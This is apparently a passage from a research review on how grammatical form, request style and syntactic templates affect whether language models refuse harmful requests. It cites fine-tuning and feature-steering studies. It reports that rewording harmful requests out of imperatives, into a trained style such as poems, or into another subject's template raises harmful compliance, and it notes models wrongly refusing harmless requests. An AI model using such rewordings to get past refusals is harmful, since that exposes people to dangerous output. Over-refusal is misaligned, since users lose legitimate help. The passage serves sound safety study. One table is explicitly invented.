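The models might have failed because unfamiliar grammar kept them from recognizing harm. To check, Klerings and colleagues looked for information about harm in the models' activations. They averaged the activations for harmful imperatives, did the same for harmless imperatives that looked harmful, and classified new requests by which average they resembled more. This method classified about 70% of imperatives correctly and did about equally well on the other seven forms.

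An accuracy of 70% is modest, since guessing would be right half the time, and the test used only 30% of the requests. But accuracy hardly changed between forms, while the rate of harmful answers changed a lot. The information about harm was about equally available in every form, but the models used it less in some.

### A feature for commands

Klerings and colleagues then looked for what else influences refusal, mainly in Gemma-2 2B. Earlier researchers had found a direction in the model's activations that controls refusal: the further the activations lie along it, the more likely the model is to refuse. The new study searched earlier layers for features that push the activations that way. A feature here is a direction that corresponds to a recognisable property of the text, such as being a command. The search worked as follows:

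1. The researchers took harmful requests that the model had answered. Small changes are most informative here, because they might turn an answer into a refusal.
2. They calculated how strongly each feature would increase the refusal signal, R. This is d · ∇R, where d is the feature's direction and ∇R, the gradient, shows which changes to the activations would raise R fastest.
3. They kept features that were more active in imperatives than in another grammatical form.
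4. From the 50 highest-ranked features in each of the first five layers, they chose some whose automatically written labels mentioned grammar or phrasing.
5. They strengthened or weakened each chosen feature while the model read a request, using it as a steering vector.

The second step comes from *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* (Lee, Breck and Arditi, 2025). In one of the paper's examples, a request about hugging, the feature that most influenced refusal was one for sexual content. The method can therefore find features of content as well as grammar.

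The feature with the strongest effect in Gemma-2 2B had a label about imperative verbs and commands. The model had answered 97 of the harmful requests that were phrased in non-imperative forms. Strengthening the feature made the model refuse all 97, whereas strengthening random features by the same amount produced refusals in about 18% of cases. Similar features in two larger models had similar effects.

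| Model | Harmful requests: answer became a refusal | Harmless requests: answer became a refusal | Harmful imperatives: refusal became a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 100% | 55% | 8% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 97% | 58% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 98% | 44% | 3% |

The first column covers requests the model answered before the change, strengthening a feature for commands or instructions. The last covers weakening it.

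The random features are a weak comparison because the researchers chose the command feature partly for its ability to increase the refusal signal. The result shows that the command feature can cause refusals, but a better test of whether grammar matters would compare it with features that are linked to refusal just as strongly and have nothing to do with grammar.

Imperative wording seems to make refusal easier to trigger when a request also looks harmful. Klerings and colleagues conclude that it is necessary for refusal but not sufficient. There is good evidence that it isn't sufficient. Strengthening the feature had less effect on harmless requests, and three models almost never refused 60 everyday requests worded as imperatives. But calling it necessary is too strong, because Gemma-2 2B refused 98 of the 100 harmful requests when they were worded as statements, and weakening the feature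 rarely made the model answer harmful imperatives.

This also fits the model's mistakes on harmless requests. It wrongly refused them most often in the same grammatical forms in which it most often refused harmful requests. It refused 25% of harmless requests phrased as imperatives and 30% of those phrased as statements, but only 8% to 17% in the other forms.

However, grammar and meaning may not be fully separate here, because a command to write something and a question on the same subject can reasonably call for different answers. The features in the larger models had labels about "instructions" and "guidance", so they may represent being told to do something, regardless of the grammar. Bock and Loebell faced a similar difficulty when they tried to separate sentence structure from the roles in an event.

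### Imperatives in the training data

Klerings and colleagues suspected that the models had learned this dependence from unbalanced training prompts. They examined the data used to turn three families of base models into chat models and classified the last sentence of each English prompt as an imperative or a question.

| Model family | Sample responses | Preference training | Reinforcement learning |
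|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3 | 87% imperative | 81% | 84% |
| Apertus | 59% | 81% | – |
| Tulu-3 | 73% | 82% | 60% |

About 96% of the sentences were also in the active voice. In the Olmo-3 and Tulu-3 models, differences between grammatical forms were already present after the first stage. Later stages widened some of these differences and narrowed others.

Models refuse imperatives most reliably, but the excess of imperatives in the training data doesn't by itself explain why. Most training prompts are harmless, and the model learns to answer them, so the excess should, if anything, link imperatives with compliance. The harmful prompts in the Olmo-3 and Tulu-3 data were also more evenly balanced between imperatives and questions than the rest. The relevant figure should be how often each form leads to a refusal, which the overall percentages don't show.

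### Retraining with varied requests

The researchers tested the effect of the training data directly by fine-tuning three versions of the base Llama-3.1-8B model on a tenth of the Tulu-3 sample responses. The data for one version contained no safety examples. The data for the other two contained 1% safety examples, which were all imperatives for one version and a mixture of forms for the other. The table shows how often each version gave at least one harmful answer in ten attempts.

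| Safety examples in training | Imperatives | Average of the other seven forms | Range of the other seven forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 70% | 27% to 90% |
| Imperatives only | 0% | 47% | 5% to 85% |
| Mixed forms | 23% | 10% | 7% to 13% |

The mixed examples cut harmful answers from 85% to 8% for the grammatical form that had the highest rate. But they raised the rate for imperatives from 0% to 23%, so imperatives then had the highest rate. The model's scores on four tests of general ability hardly changed.

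Spreading harmful training prompts over more grammatical forms could make imperatives less safe. Suppose a training set has 10,000 prompts, 100 of them harmful, and 73% of the harmless ones are imperatives. If every harmful prompt is an imperative, 1.4% of imperatives lead to a refusal and no other prompts do. If the harmful prompts are spread evenly over eight forms, only 0.2% of imperatives lead to a refusal, compared with 3.2% of the other prompts, so imperative wording becomes evidence against a refusal rather than for one.

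This suggests that developers should balance refusals against ordinary answers within each grammatical form. Varying only the harmful prompts can move the weakness to a different form. Klerings and colleagues note that their model was trained on only a tenth of the usual data, so the effect on imperatives might shrink with more data.

This explanation is incomplete, because the version without safety examples already answered harmful imperatives much less often than most other forms. The imperative safety examples widened that gap. The initial gap may exist because the ordinary data contained some refusals. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) points out that models trained on people's chats with ChatGPT pick up some of its refusals. The base model may also have learned the difference from its original training text.

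Bianchi and colleagues had found a mismatch in the opposite direction. They fine-tuned LLaMA models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and up to 2,000 safety examples, with the harmful prompts phrased as either questions or instructions. Models trained to refuse harmful questions complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained to refuse harmful instructions. An even mixture worked about as well as instructions alone. Refusal therefore carries over best to the forms in which the model learned it, and isn't tied to imperatives in particular.

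### Styles that models learn to obey

Ordinary training examples can also teach a model to comply with certain styles of request. In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) separated the subject of a request from the words that set the answer's style, such as "create a list of" in a request for healthy snacks. Across 2,134 harmful requests, 32 of 36 models gave more harmful answers to the full request than to the subject alone.

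That comparison is hard to interpret because a bare subject doesn't specify a task. The fine-tuning experiments are more convincing. Xiao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on harmless instructions that either all asked for a list or all asked for a poem. The model then gave harmful answers more often overall, with the largest increase for harmful requests in the style it was trained on.

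After training on 10,000 requests for poems, the model's rate of harmful answers to requests for poems rose by 39 points. When the training data also included 50 ordinary safety examples, the rate rose by only 17 points, and when it instead included 50 safety examples that asked for poems, the rate fell slightly. As in the retraining experiment, the model's response to a form of request depended on whether it had been trained to answer or refuse requests in that form.

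### Sentence templates and subject areas

Models can also learn to associate a sentence pattern with a topic. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) studies syntactic templates, which are common sequences of parts of speech, such as adverb, verb, noun. In its best-known example, a model answered "France" both to "Where is Paris located?" and to the meaningless "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same template.

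To test this under controlled conditions, they fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on 21,606 facts from Wikipedia. Each kind of fact, such as a place's country or a work's genre, always appeared in its own template. They then tested the models with a fact's usual template and with one from another subject area. The table shows how often the largest chat model (13 billion parameters) answered correctly.

| Change to the wording | Usual template | Another subject's template |
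|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Words with opposite meanings | 93% | 56% |
| Random words | 13% | 24% |
| Same meaning in a new structure | 84% | 50% |

The model often ignored a reversal of meaning if the template was familiar. But it usually failed on random words, so the Paris example isn't typical of this experiment. In the MIT news article *Researchers discover a shortcoming that makes LLMs less reliable*, Zewe overstates the result by reporting that models often answered correctly when the question was complete nonsense.

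The drop with another subject's template is also less surprising given how vague the questions were. Shaib and colleagues deliberately used phrases such as one thing having "a fundamental association" with another, so the template was often the only clue to which fact they wanted. When they asked about Catalonia in the template for what kind of thing something is, the model answered "province" instead of "Spain", which is a sensible answer to the question that template had stood for in training. The experiment shows that models can learn to treat grammar as a sign of the subject, but not that grammar would override a clearly worded question.

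Shaib and colleagues also found large drops in existing models' scores. When they replaced words with synonyms in a tweet sentiment task, GPT-4o scored 69% with one group of templates and 36% with the other. However, they had grouped the templates by whether the model answered correctly with the original wording, and templates that had already caused errors would probably cause more, whatever the reason. They also couldn't confirm that GPT-4o had been trained on these templates.

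In a further test, adding templates from harmless subject areas to harmful requests often made an OLMo-2 chat model refuse less, though some combinations made it refuse more. This would fit if the model had learned to associate certain templates with subjects in which its training data contained no refusals.

Models learn syntactic templates long before safety training. According to *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (2024), an OLMo model already predicted common templates much better than other text at its first saved checkpoint, after 4 billion tokens. Fine-tuning can then attach answers or refusals to patterns the model already represents.

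### Why these effects aren't priming

The models in these refusal experiments read a single request with no prime before it. Researchers measured whether the models answered, not whether they reused the request's grammar.

Priming and long-term learning may be hard to tell apart in people, since the same process produces both in Chang and colleagues' network. They are easier to separate in a language model, because a habit learned in training is present at the start of every conversation, while a demonstration affects the model only when it is in the context.

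An experiment on demonstrations therefore needs a baseline without demonstrations for each grammatical form of the final request. It should also vary the grammar of the demonstrated requests independently of the final request's grammar. The table gives invented rates of harmful compliance for such an experiment.

| Requests in the demonstrations | Final request is a command | Final request has another form |
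|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 2% | 20% |
| Commands | 11% | 50% |
| Other form | 8% | 60% |

The first row shows the habit learned in training. In the other rows, demonstrations multiply the odds of compliance by four when their grammar differs from the final request's, and by six when it matches. A priming account would predict this extra effect of matching grammar. The effect would resemble the lexical boost, but a model could also produce it by matching the request to similar earlier ones and copying the responses to them.

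The effect of matching demonstrations would look much larger for the other form in percentage points (40 against 9) only because that form has a higher starting rate.

Dai and Patel used the same final requests for every mixture of harmful and harmless demonstrations, so a trained response to the grammar of those requests can't explain why the mixtures had different effects. The results with the harmless rewrites make the grammar of the demonstrated requests an unlikely explanation too. But they did not vary that grammar separately, so we can't tell from their experiment whether demonstrations have more influence when their grammar matches that of the final request.

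A more direct test would be to give the same demonstrations to the two versions of Llama that Klerings and colleagues trained on safety examples, one with imperatives only and one with mixed forms. If the extra effect of matching grammar comes from the context, it should appear in both versions, even though their refusal behavior differs greatly without demonstrations. If it appears only in the version trained on imperatives, it probably depends on what that version learned about refusing imperatives.
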